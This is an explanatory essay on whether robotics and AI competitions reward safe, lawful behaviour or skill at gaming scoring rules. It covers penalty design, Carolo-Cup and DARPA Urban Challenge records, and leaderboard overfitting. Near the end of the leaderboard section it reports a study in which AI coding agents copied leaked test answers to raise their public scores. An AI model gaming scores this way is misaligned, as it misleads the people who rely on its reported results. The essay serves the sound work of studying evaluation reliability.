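# Do robot and AI competitions measure safe and lawful behavior, or skill at the rules?

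## How competitions put a score on safe and lawful behavior

A competition benchmark is an organized event or standing leaderboard that ranks entries from different teams on a common task under published rules. Robotics entries have included soccer-playing humanoids, driverless off-road vehicles and one-tenth-scale cars that park themselves. Many of these contests score conduct as well as speed or distance. Officials or software check whether a vehicle gave way, kept to the speed limit and stayed clear of obstacles, and the results affect the team's ranking. A high ranking may show that a machine behaves safely and lawfully, or only that its team has learned one course and one scoring formula.

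Contests became popular as benchmarks because a robotics lab usually tests its own robot, on tasks it chose, in the building where it built the robot. In *Robot Competitions* (2006), Behnke argued that a contest removes some of these difficulties by making every team solve the same task at the same place and time, outside its own lab. Behnke also pointed out that a video of a robot working once does not show that it always works. Winfield and Studley (2023), in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, count established competitions among the field's benchmarks. They call benchmarks informal standards because they don't go through a standards body's drafting and approval procedures. A prize also differs from a certificate, which is an independent body's written assurance that a product meets specific requirements. A team wins a prize by beating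 the other entries, which may all have driven badly.

Contests differ in how many chances a team gets. The 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, which the US government ran to promote autonomous driving, was decided on a single day in the Mojave Desert. As Behnke recounts, 23 finalists started the 213 km course, five finished, and the fastest won $2 million. (The 2007 Urban Challenge added traffic and traffic law.) Luck matters a good deal in a single run, but teams also have no official score to tune against beforehand. In an annual league, teams can try again each year. RoboCup has held robot soccer championships since 1997, so a team can return with a year's experience of the rules, while the organizers change them to keep the task hard.

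On a standing online leaderboard, teams upload software whenever they like, a simulator scores it, and they revise and upload again. Even a short contest can draw many submissions. *Accessible Interfaces for the Development and Deployment of Robotic Platforms* (2023) reports about 2,000 submissions from about 110 users, or about 18 per user, in the online phase of the first AI Driving Olympics, which took entries from October 2018 to December 8, the day before its live final. Each submission was a chance to learn about the scoring as well as about driving.

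### Capability, compliance and the ways around them

In one kind of contest, a model car must stop for three seconds at every stop line. The car's capability is what it can do across all the situations the contest is meant to represent, including ones the contest doesn't contain. A capable car can find stop lines and halt at them on roads it has never driven, in poor light or with half the paint missing. Compliance means following the stated rule during the task, which here means stopping for three seconds at each line. A car can easily have one without the other. A capable car may break the rule because it is running with a setting that skips the stop, and a car that can't detect stop lines will comply perfectly on a course that has none.

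Rule-gaming means raising the score in a way that the rules permit or the officials fail to detect, without improving what the organizers want to measure. Suppose the organizers deduct five points for a missed stop, but a car that stops loses enough time to lower its score by six. The team can then score one point higher by letting the car drive through.

Now suppose the team knows that the only stop line is 14 m after the second bend. It can program the car to stop there without detecting the line. This is overfitting to a course, which means tuning a system to the particular track, map or task set used for scoring, so that it does worse on an equivalent new one. Organizers can counter this with a withheld course, whose details teams do not get before their scored run.

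Cheating means breaking a rule that applies to the team. A student who uses a hidden radio link to brake the car at the stop line has cheated, even if the stop looked good.

Whether exploiting a rule counts as cheating depends on the rulebook. Formula Student Germany's *Formula Student Rules 2026*, written for university teams that build small race cars, treat a violation of a rule's intent as a violation of the rule. Under a clause like that, officials could punish the decision to drive through and accept the penalty, which would be an ordinary tactic in a contest that publishes only a list of penalties.

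### How a rule enters the result

Organizers have at least six ways to make a safety or traffic rule count, and teams should respond differently to each.

The bluntest method is to make safe behavior a condition of entry. Before a driverless car may race under the Formula Student rules, it must accelerate by itself to at least 40 km/h within 20 m. Someone then triggers its emergency brake by remote control, and the car has to stop safely within a set distance. The scoring gives teams no reason to do better than pass, because a car that stops in half the permitted distance earns no more points for it than one that barely passes.

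Officials can also disqualify a car. In Formula Student, they do so for a breach that concerns safety or the environment, such as an oil leak. No lap time can make up for disqualification, so a team in contention should avoid coming close to a breach. But the loss is still limited. A team that expects to finish last loses almost nothing, and a team that puts the risk of disqualification at one in fifty may accept it for a large gain in speed.

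A time or distance penalty is a fixed amount per violation. Formula Student officials add 2 s for each cone a car knocks over in most disciplines, and 10 s for leaving the track in the longer ones. The team compares the penalty with what the violation gains. Penalties can also rank conduct oddly. Under the 2017 rules for the parking event at Carolo-Cup, a German contest for model cars, hitting an obstacle added 5 s, while choosing the roomiest parking space added 15 s (Carolo-Cup, 2016). A car that bumped a cardboard box on its way into the tightest space but ended up correctly placed would therefore finish 10 s ahead of an equally quick car that parked cleanly in the roomiest one.

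Some contests let teams cancel penalties. At the Bosch Future Mobility Challenge, a model-car contest, each team in May 2026 could call off one attempt within the first 60 s, according to the contest's *The competition days*. Doing so erased the team's penalties but not the time it had used, so a team that committed a violation in the first minute could lose only some seconds.

When a score is multiplied by a penalty factor, the same penalty takes more from a car that is otherwise doing well. In its finals, the Automotive AI Challenge multiplies the distance a vehicle covers through a set of curves by one minus the penalties. A penalty of 0.2 would take 20 m from a vehicle that has covered 100 m, but only 4 m from one that has covered 20 m. The driving score in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, likewise multiplies the share of the route that the car finishes by a factor that falls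 with each infraction, meaning a violation that the contest detects and records. Strong entrants therefore have the most to gain from reducing their infractions, while a weak one may do better to work on getting further.

A competition can also use rule violations as a tie-breaker. *Driving SMARTS Competition at NeurIPS 2022* (Rasouli, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in simulated traffic that ranked entries by the share of scenarios they failed, then by average time, then by resemblance to human driving, and last by traffic violations. Each measure counted only when entries tied on all the earlier ones. Average times seldom match exactly, so the ranking gave teams almost no reason to reduce traffic violations unless doing so also improved an earlier measure.

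Competitions also leave some decisions to judges. Formula Student officials may waive a penalty when a car was avoiding an accident, and they may penalize contact between vehicles with anything from two minutes to disqualification. Under Carolo-Cup's *Carolo-Master-Cup@Home Regulations 2022* (2021), a jury ranked videos that teams had made of their own cars. Judges with this discretion can punish tricks that the rule writers did not foresee. But they are harder to predict than a formula, and teams benefit from learning what impresses them.

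### A worked deduction: the Carolo-Cup

Penalties in the Carolo-Cup are easy to calculate with because referees deduct them in meters. Student teams have brought one-tenth-scale self-driving cars to the Technical University of Braunschweig for the contest since 2008. Berger (2014) notes in *From a Competition for Self-Driving Miniature Cars to a Standardized Experimental Platform* that the cars drive on a previously unknown track.

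In the obstacle event of 2018 a car had two minutes to cover as much distance as it could, past cardboard boxes, intersections, crosswalks and speed-limit zones. Carolo-Cup's *Carolo Cup Regulations* for that year include these deductions:

| Violation in the obstacle event | Deduction | Limit on counting |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a crosswalk | 30 m | none |
| Violating right of way | 20 m | none |
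| Passing in a no-passing zone or intersection | 10 m | none |
| Breaking the speed limit | 10 m | once per section |
| Hitting an obstacle | 5 m | none |
| Misusing the turn indicators | 5 m | first three |

In the contest's other driving event, Free Drive, a faulty brake light also cost 5 m, up to three times.

Suppose one car covers 150 m, ignores right of way once and signals wrongly five times. The referees deduct 20 m for the right-of-way offense and 15 m for the first three wrong signals. The fourth and fifth carry no penalty, so the car scores 115 m. It beats a second car that covers 110 m without a fault.

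Whether a team should plan to break a rule depends on how long obeying it takes. Berger gives a speed of 1.31 m/s for the top team in the 2013 obstacle event. At that speed, the 20 m penalty for a right-of-way violation equals about 15 s of driving, and the 30 m penalty for a crosswalk violation about 23 s. A stop line requires a stop of at least 3 s, plus however long the other vehicle needs to cross. Unless the wait is very long, the team does better to give way, which is presumably what the rule-makers wanted.

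Speeding comes out differently. The rules scale a 30 km/h sign down to 0.83 m/s. A car that holds 1.31 m/s through the zone saves enough time to drive about 0.58 m elsewhere for every meter of zone, and it pays 10 m however far over the limit it goes. Once the zone is longer than about 17 m, speeding pays. (The 2013 speed comes from an easier course, so the exact figure is only an illustration.)

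A multiplier makes the reward for obeying a traffic rule depend on the rest of the car's score. In Carolo-Cup's *Carolo-Master-Cup Regulations 2020* (2019), the multiplier starts at 1.0 and rises by 0.2 each time the car respects right of way, a speed limit or a crosswalk. Giving way therefore adds 20 m to the score of a car that has 100 m after penalties, and 40 m to the score of a car that has 200 m.

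Berger thinks that several teams accepted riskier driving and more penalties in 2010 to cover more distance in the event without obstacles, where the best result was far above those of other years. Berger inferred this from charts of distances and penalty meters, so it is suggestive evidence of what the teams intended. Careful driving could also win, as when the team from Ulm University cut its penalty meters from 2010 to 2012 and won the same event in 2012.

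### What the officials can see

These calculations cover only recorded violations. The Carolo-Cup regulations for 2018 and 2020 warn that devices for checking speed "might be present". If a team believes that a device is there half the time, the expected deduction falls from 10 m to 5 m, and speeding becomes worthwhile in any zone longer than about 9 m. In 2020, referees did the rest of the checking, each watching a section of the track. Teams supplied some of the referees, who had to stand back while their own car ran. A referee can easily see a car in the wrong lane, but it is harder to tell 0.9 m/s from the permitted 0.83 m/s by eye.

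Organizers exclude some violations earlier, when they decide what to count. Under the Free Drive rules, teams are to ignore stop lines and right of way, so a car can win that event without giving way. Even in the obstacle event, cars have had to recognize and obey traffic signs only since 2017, according to Technische Universität Braunschweig. The Driving SMARTS contest included a left turn at a T-intersection, partly to test whether the software follows a stop sign. But the violation measure, as Rasouli and colleagues define it, counted only speeding and driving in the wrong direction, so a car that rolled past the sign and hit nothing lost no points on that measure. With the videos of 2022, the jury could judge only what the teams chose to film.

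Organizers can count missing evidence against a team. Formula Student Germany requires electric cars to carry a data logger that checks their power use, and officials treat unavailable data as a violation. Without such a rule, a clean record may mean either that the car drove lawfully or that nobody could have detected a violation.

### Evidence that bears on the question

A ranking alone cannot separate these explanations, so several kinds of evidence are needed. Researchers can work out in theory when a team gains more from tailoring its system to the scoring formula than from improving its behavior, but this does not show that any team did so. Road contests with human judges provide evidence of real conduct in traffic, but only from a small number of runs. Contests in which organizers varied how much teams knew about the course help separate general skill from memorization of the track.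 Rescoring a driving system under a second formula shows how much its standing depended on the first. Separate tests of rule-following show whether contest scores predict rule-following outside the contest.

Head-to-head racing is a harder case because aggressive driving can win outright. Researchers can then check what happens to the winning behavior under stricter rules. Old rulebooks show which loopholes the organizers thought worth closing. The most recent evidence comes from public contests in which people score by getting AI agents to commit policy violations, which are actions that the operator's stated rules forbid.

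## What theory predicts when teams compete on a safety score

Behnke favored contests partly because they give teams a common task away from the home lab. Behnke also concluded that the contest is an objective measure despite the randomness of single soccer games. As evidence that the better robots usually win, Behnke cited Team Osaka, which in 2006 won RoboCup's Best Humanoid title for the third year in a row. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) extends this view to generative AI.

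Anderson, Baltes and Cheng (2011), who had helped to run robot contests, warned in *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research* that a benchmark can introduce unwarranted biases by rewarding solutions that work only under its own rules.

### Whether the better team wins, and what it wins with

If ten equally good teams had entered each year, the winner of the first title would have had a one-in-100 chance of winning the next two, so luck alone is a poor explanation for Team Osaka's three straight titles. But the streak shows only that the contest rewarded something the team kept from year to year. That may have been better robotics, a robot whose build happened to suit the rules, or a good loophole.

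RoboCup's simulation league, in which programs play soccer on a server, allows a stricter check because its games are easy to repeat. In *Simulation leagues*, Budden, Wang and colleagues (2014) replayed the 2012 and 2013 competitions, with every pair of each year's top eight teams playing about 1,000 games. In the 2012 replay, the official champion came second and the seventh-placed team came third. In the 2013 replay, the official top two kept their places, but the fourth-placed team came last. The number of places each team moved added up to 12 in both years. The total would be 0 if the official ranking matched the replay exactly, and 21 on average if the ranking were random.

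The official tournaments had used only 20 games in 2012 and 16 in 2013. Budden and colleagues proposed a 32-game format in which every team plays every other team once before the placing matches, and this cut the discrepancy by 75% for 2012 and 67% for 2013. The league adopted the format in 2014. A second paper with the same main title, *Simulation leagues* (2014), found a similarly small discrepancy that year. So organizers can make a ranking more reliable by adding games, at least when games are easy to run.

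Repeated runs with physical robots are expensive, and no two are exactly alike. In *What can robotics research learn from computer vision research?*, Corke, Dayoub and colleagues (2020) explain that noise in the first camera image slightly alters how the robot moves, so it takes the second image from a slightly different place, and the runs diverge. They favor competitions but regard simulation as the only repeatable way to compare robots.

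Anderson and colleagues worried more about teams winning with special hardware instead of intelligence. In RoboCup's small-size league, teams fitted their robots with devices that chip the ball or hold it against the robot. These devices were easier to develop than intelligent play. The 2005 rescue contest gave a higher score for detecting a victim with several kinds of sensor. An operator could find a victim through the robot's camera and then flag the same spot again with heat, motion and carbon dioxide detectors. Teams also had a say in the rules, so a team that had invested in a special device had a reason to keep it legal.

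These examples show that contests can reward narrow solutions, but not how much the rankings depended on those solutions, because Anderson and colleagues did not test the robots outside their contests. They also credit contests with making failures visible to an audience, whereas a lab can leave a failure out of its paper. That advantage matters a lot for safety. Behnke concedes that because a contest tests whole systems, it is often unclear which component made the difference. For example, a car that stops at every crosswalk may have an excellent pedestrian detector, or it may just be slow.

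Anderson and colleagues propose breadth as a remedy. In 2009, HuroCup, the humanoid contest they helped to organize, had eight events, from basketball to a 42.195 m marathon. Each team had to use a single robot for all eight, and the organizers added up its scores. A special throwing motor may help in basketball, but its weight hurts in weight lifting and in the runs. Breadth discourages a trick when the trick loses points in other events, but unsafe driving may not lose points elsewhere. If one event in eight scored safe conduct, a team could neglect it and make up the points in the other seven. Very broad tasks also make comparison harder. In contests run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, teams tackled different pieces of a large task, and Anderson and colleagues considered the entries extremely difficult to compare.

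### The price of a violation

Suppose a contest ranks cars by time and adds a fixed penalty for each violation. One car finishes in 80 minutes with three violations, and another finishes in 100 minutes with none. If the penalty is 5 minutes, the fast car's total is 95 minutes and it wins. If the penalty is 7 minutes, its total is 101 and the other car wins, though neither car has driven differently. The order changes at a penalty of 6 minutes 40 seconds, which is the fast car's 20-minute lead divided by its three violations.

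This break-even penalty changes as the cars improve. If next year's fast car finishes in 70 minutes with the same three violations, the organizers must add more than 10 minutes per violation to put the clean car ahead. A penalty that worked for several years can therefore stop working even if the rules stay the same.

Missed violations can also change the winner. With a 7-minute penalty for each violation, the fast car loses by one minute, and only if officials record all three. If they have an 80% chance of catching each violation, they catch all three only about half the time, and the fast car wins the rest.

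The same two cars fare differently under other kinds of rules. Under the multiplier rule, if the organizers score average speed and give the clean car 100 points, the fast car starts with 125.

| Rule | Fast car, three violations | Clean car | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 minutes per violation | 95 min | 100 min | Fast car |
| Add 7 minutes per violation | 101 min | 100 min | Clean car |
| Disqualify for any violation | No result | 100 min | Clean car |
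| Multiply by 0.95 per violation | 107 points | 100 points | Fast car |
| Multiply by 0.90 per violation | 91 points | 100 points | Clean car |

With a factor of 0.90, the fast car loses 12.5 points for the first violation, 11.3 for the second and 10.1 for the third. Because each penalty is smaller than the last, the multiplier deters violations least when a car is already driving badly. With only two violations, the car would have scored 101 points and finished first. When organizers multiply the distance covered instead of the speed, as in CARLA, a car may score more by stopping early than by driving on and committing an infraction.

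Disqualification guarantees that the clean car wins this pair however slow it is, but it treats three violations the same as thirty and encourages teams that are behind to gamble. Suppose ten other teams know that they will lose to the clean car if they drive carefully. Each has a faster setting that finishes in 80 minutes but breaks a rule in seven runs out of ten. A team that cares only about first place should use it, because second place is worth no more to that team than disqualification. If the runs are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten finishes without a violation, so the winner will almost certainly be a car that breaks the rules in most of its runs.

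Very high penalties can distort driving in the other direction, by making cars too slow. Suppose a violation adds an hour to a team's time, and a car driving at normal speed commits one in every five runs. On average, the team gains by taking up to 12 extra minutes per run to avoid violations. The car may then drive with welcome caution, or it may crawl along and block a junction, depending on whether the organizers also penalize obstruction.

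### How little a clean run shows

Even an ideal penalty applies only to what happened during the run. A car that commits a serious violation in one run out of three would be intolerable on a public road, but it will still have a clean final two times in three. In a field of eleven such cars, about seven will look clean, and the number will be between six and nine in four fields out of five.

A single clean run barely separates good cars from bad ones. Suppose half the entrants fail in one run out of three and the other half in one run out of thirty. Before the final, an observer should give any one car a 50% chance of belonging to the better half, and a clean finish raises that chance only to 59%. Organizers would need to see eight clean runs in a row from one car to rule out a failure rate of one in three with 95% confidence.

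The same reasoning applies to distance. If a car covers 60 miles without a collision, its true rate could still be as high as about one collision per 20 miles, at 95% confidence. A car with that rate would average three collisions in 60 miles and have a chance of e⁻³, or about 5%, of having none. Dividing three by the number of collision-free miles gives this upper limit for any distance.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, estimated that demonstrating road safety would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives one of their figures. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to demonstrate, at 95% confidence, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which was roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States. This distance comes from the same calculation, three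 divided by the death rate, and is about 4.6 million times the 60-mile run. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would need twelve and a half years to cover it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

Contests measure common failures better than rare ones. Three hundred miles without a violation are enough to show, at the same confidence, that a car commits fewer than one violation per 100 miles. Organizers can also pack a course with junctions and merging traffic, so that each mile tests more than an ordinary mile would. But the 300-mile calculation assumes that each mile is an independent trial. Ten laps of a six-mile course are good evidence of how a car drives on that course, but much weaker evidence of how it would drive on 60 miles of other roads.

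### Learning a hidden test from its scores

A simulator eases the shortage of data by making it easy to do many runs, but it creates another problem, which researchers call adaptive overfitting. A team that revises its software after each score on a standing leaderboard will gradually fit its choices to that test, even if the organizers never reveal it. The team's score then rises on those test cases without a matching improvement on new cases of the same kind.

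Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show that a team with no skill can climb a leaderboard by combining random guesses. Suppose the hidden test is a list of yes-or-no answers. The team submits many lists of random guesses, and by chance about half of them score above 50%. It keeps those lists and takes their majority answer to each question. Each list it kept is right slightly more often than wrong on the scored questions, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 scored questions and 1,000 submissions, the combined list would get roughly 61% of the scored questions right, but still only 50% of any others.

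A team on a driving leaderboard could do something similar without meaning to. It adjusts its planner, the part of the system that chooses the path and speed, and keeps each change that raises the score. Some of those changes improve the driving in general, while others help only on the hidden routes.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits how much a team learns from each submission. The organizers choose a step, say one point. If a new entry beats the team's previous best by more than the step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old one. A team with 70 points that submits versions scoring 69.2, 70.4 and 70.9 sees 70 each time and can't tell which was best. A version scoring 71.3 raises the displayed score to 71.

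The Ladder works because, on a 100-point scale, the displayed score can change only about a hundred times, however many entries a team submits. Blum and Hardt prove that with k submissions and n test cases, its worst-case error grows no faster than the cube root of log(k)/n. When organizers publish every score to several decimals, as the machine learning contest platform Kaggle did, an attacker can produce an error that grows with the square root of k/n. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions makes that error ten times as large but raises the Ladder's bound by only about a quarter.

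Blum and Hardt also devised a version of the Ladder that sets its step size from the statistical uncertainty in each comparison. They ran it on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the ranking hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the test mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm. The evidence that it protects a leaderboard comes from the proof and from simulated attacks.

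A team can weaken the Ladder's protection by opening several accounts and pooling what it learns. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

A safety contest has a further difficulty because it measures several things at once. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied leaderboards that let users weigh criteria such as task performance, safety and cost in different ways. With a single score, a team learns something new only when its entry sets a record. If a leaderboard reports speed, collisions and right of way separately, a team can also learn from an entry that is best under some weighting of the three but not best overall. For any fixed number of criteria, the necessary test size still grows only with the logarithm of k, the number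 of submissions, but it rises exponentially as organizers add criteria. Once the number of criteria reaches about the logarithm of k, the test must grow with the square root of k, and the Ladder loses its advantage.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks. Each of their entries was a random rule for sending questions to one of two existing models, and the final entry combined the rules that had received favorable feedback. When the leaderboard released task-by-task results for promising entries, the final entry came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95.2% of trials. When it released only new overall records, this happened in 48.5% of trials. These were deliberate attacks with 2,048 to 32,768 submissions each. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development leads to the same problem.

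### What happened on real leaderboards

Kaggle scores every submission on two separate portions of the test data. Teams see only the public score during the contest, and the private score decides the winner. If teams had overfitted to the public portion, their private scores would be worse than their public ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which covers 15 years of the platform, describes public scores as easy to overfit.

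Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 contests and found that serious overfitting was rare. Among the contests they examined closely, the one with the most submissions (35,247) had almost identical public and private scores. Even among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the gap was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. Using a finer statistical test, they did find more gaps than chance should produce, which could mean mild overfitting or just that many teams submitted similar models.

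Of 34 contests scored by accuracy, five had larger average gaps. Four had test sets that were small or effectively small, and the organizers of the fifth had not split the data at random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues examined the same worry in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had used for almost ten years, by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. On the new test sets, image classifiers' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and by 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10.

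The drop does not fit the pattern expected from overfitting. If reuse of the test had caused it, the latest models should have lost the most, since their designers had the most earlier results to learn from. Instead, models with higher original scores tended to lose less. Each extra point on the original test went with 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The models' ranking also barely changed. Recht and colleagues thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder. When they chose images from the same pool in different ways, average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points below the original to 2.1 points above it. They could not rule out that reuse had lowered every model's score by about the same amount.

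In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a statistical bias in how the replication had matched the difficulty of the images. After they corrected it, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7 ± 1.0 point drop on ImageNet remained unexplained.

These studies are good evidence that people can reuse a large test many times and still learn which entry is better. A safety score also has to show how safe each entry is. If the leading car and its rivals all collide twice as often on new streets as in the contest, the contest has picked the right winner, but the collision rates it reported are half what they are on new streets.

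Driving tests are also much smaller than they look. One of Kaggle's outliers had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people. A simulator can likewise record many hours of driving, but if those hours come from ten routes, the test has something closer to ten independent cases. Withholding the routes stops a team from memorizing them directly, but it doesn't add any independent cases.

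Recent contests with small tests have had more problems. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a contest for AI agents in which one entry scored 45.45 on the public test and 63.64 on the private test. Its private score would have put it ahead of several entries that had led it by 18 points on the public test. The paper attributes this to teams tuning their entries to the public score. But the scores are multiples of one eleventh, so 18 points may be only two tasks, and chance could explain much of the reversal.

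*Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) followed the design decisions behind one entry in a contest on measuring muscles in ultrasound images, where the public test had 103 frames. Decisions that had raised the public score a lot also helped on the private test, while those with public gains below about 0.01 tended not to. The Ladder hides small gains for this reason. The organizers of ARC, a reasoning benchmark, have acknowledged a similar risk. By 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores against the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

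Teams can also benefit from chance without learning anything from the scores. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes, some companies tested several versions privately and published only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) estimates by simulation that testing ten versions raises the top score by about 100 points. A racing team that could make ten runs and submit the cleanest would benefit in the same way.

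All of this assumes that the test answers stay hidden. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave 13 AI coding agents a set of machine learning tasks, left the answers to the public test in the workspace, and kept asking for a higher public score. In 403 of 1,326 runs, the agents used shortcuts such as copying the answers, which did not improve their scores on a hidden test. More capable agents did this more often, and under heavier pressure the first shortcut appeared in the fourth round rather than about the twentieth. In a further test, explicitly banning such shortcuts reduced the share of runs containing them from 100% to 8.3%.

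## Road contests judged against traffic law

Software can log every violation in a simulated contest, but on real streets somebody has to notice each one. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tried to do this on November 3, 2007, when it held the Urban Challenge at a former air force base in Victorville, California. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Urban Challenge* (2006) describes the task as driving 60 miles through traffic in less than six hours, obeying traffic laws, with no human driver.

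### From 89 applicants to 11 finalists

According to DARPA, 89 teams applied, 35 were invited to the qualifying event, 11 reached the final and six finished. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008), who built the winning car, count 36 invitations in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*. They add that 53 teams had first demonstrated their cars to DARPA in simple street situations, and that only three of the six finishers needed no human intervention. Because the finalists were about one in eight applicants and DARPA had already tested them for safety, their behavior in the final is weak evidence about driverless cars of 2007 in general.

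DARPA set out what it wanted in its Technical Evaluation Criteria. Nuit Blanche's *Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007) lists many of the document's headings. Those for basic navigation include staying in lane, keeping to speed limits, halting at stop lines and keeping a distance from other vehicles. Those for basic traffic include queueing, following distance and precedence at intersections (whose turn it is to go). "Excess delay" is also a heading, so a car could not meet the criteria by standing still.

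The qualifying event lasted eight days and used three courses. In Area A, robot cars merged into and out of two-way traffic on a tight circuit. Officials timed and scored them, and the human drivers around them honked at aggressive driving. Area B was a 2.8-mile course without moving traffic, where the robots had to steer around parked vehicles and other obstacles, then pull into an assigned parking space and back out. In Area C, they had to judge when it was their turn to go at a series of four-way stops with different arrangements of traffic. Roadblocks then forced them to make a U-turn and find another route. Over the eight days, the robots hit only one of the human-driven traffic cars.

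Boss, the Chevrolet Tahoe that Carnegie Mellon University and its industrial partners had converted, ranked first in qualifying despite driving errors. In Area A, it stopped for about 20 seconds and then spent some time across the centerline. In Area C, it put two wheels on a curb during a U-turn.

### How violations became minutes

In the final, 30 professional drivers in Ford Tauruses supplied extra traffic. A chase vehicle followed each robot, and its driver could pause or disable the robot by radio. According to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007), 150 officials judged the driving by the 2007 California Driver Handbook. They could apply only the parts of the handbook that covered situations on the course. Urmson and colleagues note that the cars did not face some complications of city driving, including pedestrians and traffic lights.

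Staff along the course noted unsafe behavior. Oren (2007), who reported from the site, writes in *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007* that a reconnaissance aircraft circled all day so that officials could replay incidents. DARPA converted penalties into time, and its staff spent the night combining them with each team's elapsed time.

A team could therefore decide to accept penalties in order to drive faster. During the third mission, Oren overheard a Carnegie Mellon team member say on the radio something like "let them hit us for aggressiveness, just turn it up." This is hearsay, and it does not show that Boss went on to break a rule. Boss had little to gain from more speed anyway. Urmson and colleagues found that it spent much of its time at 9 to 10 m/s (20 to 22 mph), which they attribute to the course's speed limits. They estimate that its best possible average speed on the course was only about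 7% higher than its actual average while moving.

Boss lost more time to its own mistakes. Two mistaken U-turns made it drive an extra two miles, and the team estimated that a human could have saved it about 15 minutes by stepping in three times. A good time in the final therefore depended a great deal on how fast a car recovered from errors, which is a valuable ability but one a car can have without being especially lawful.

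Boss won the $2 million first prize. Stanford University's Junior came second and Virginia Tech's Odin third. Urmson and colleagues report a time of 4 hours, 10 minutes and 20 seconds for Boss, about 19 minutes faster than Junior and 26 minutes faster than Odin.

DARPA's accounts differ on which car crossed the line first. An archived page lists Junior as finishing at 1:43 pm and Boss a minute later, and Oren also reports that Junior was first. A later DARPA page lists Boss as finishing at 1:43 pm and Junior 19 minutes later. The later page probably gives the margin in official times as if it were the gap at the finish line. Cars started at different times and officials adjusted for stoppages, so the first car to finish did not necessarily win.

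If Boss crossed the finish line a minute after Junior and still won by 19 minutes, then start times, stoppages and penalties together made a 20-minute difference. To tell whether Boss won by driving faster or more lawfully, a reader would need to know how much each contributed.

It is unclear whether DARPA ever published the number of infractions by team. Oren and Route Fifty do not give these counts, and neither do Fletcher, Teller and colleagues (2008) in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened*, a joint study by two of the finalist teams. They compiled their own list of incidents from the webcast and the cars' logs, which suggests that they had no official list.

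Oren reports that no leading team committed a major violation, so adjusted time decided the order. But according to Urmson and colleagues, a GPS error made Odin drive partly off the road for part of the final. Odin still came third. Without the violation counts, an outsider can't tell whether the judges missed the off-road driving, penalized it lightly, or penalized it heavily and still placed Odin third.

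### Seven incidents and the people around them

Accounts differ even on how many times the robots hit each other. Urmson and colleagues mention one collision, but Fletcher and colleagues document two, along with five close calls:

| Time into race | Cars | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 h | Skynet, XAV-250, Ben | Skynet pulled out to pass a queue and met the other two coming toward it |
| 1 h 30 min | Ben, Knight Rider | Ben began to merge into the lane where Knight Rider had stopped |
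| 2 h | Caroline, Talos | Caroline turned left across Talos's path |
| 3 h | Caroline, Talos | The cars collided in an open zone |
| 4 h | Odin, Talos | Talos swerved to avoid Odin at an intersection |
| 4 h 30 min | Skynet, Talos | The cars collided at an intersection |
| 5 h 20 min | Ben, Talos | Talos turned across Ben's path |

Talos, the entry from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was involved in five of the seven. That may reflect poor driving, but MIT researchers helped to compile the list and had all of Talos's logs, so they could find its close calls more easily than other cars'.

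The number of collisions in the final depended on DARPA's officials as well as on the robots. Before the second incident, the officials had paused Knight Rider in the right lane, expecting Ben to drive past on the left. But Ben had already checked for space and started to move right. The officials had helped to cause a near miss, and they then paused Ben in time to prevent a crash.

The human drivers adapted too. When Skynet, Cornell University's car, sat paused in the oncoming lane, Ben got past it without mounting the curb, but the driver of Ben's chase vehicle drove over the curb to get around it. The traffic drivers couldn't make eye contact with a robot, and they told DARPA afterward that they had watched its front wheels to guess where it would go. The final is good evidence of how these cars behaved among alert professional drivers in cars with safety cages, but ordinary commuters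 might have given them less room.

### The GPS points

DARPA gave each team two files. The first was a road map with GPS coordinates for the roads, intersections and parking spaces. DARPA says teams received it on November 1, two days before the race, though Fletcher and colleagues say it was 24 hours before. The second file listed the checkpoints the car had to visit and came five minutes before the start. DARPA argued that this made the final a test of truly autonomous driving, because no team knew its mission in advance.

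Teams received the mission file too late to rehearse a route, but they could still prepare for the streets. MIT Technology Review's *MIT Comes in Fourth at Urban Challenge, Plays by Different Rules* (2007) reports that the leaders of the winning teams described doing this at a press conference after the awards. Once they knew the course, they said, they had programmed the GPS coordinates of points along it into their cars, which the article says DARPA allowed.

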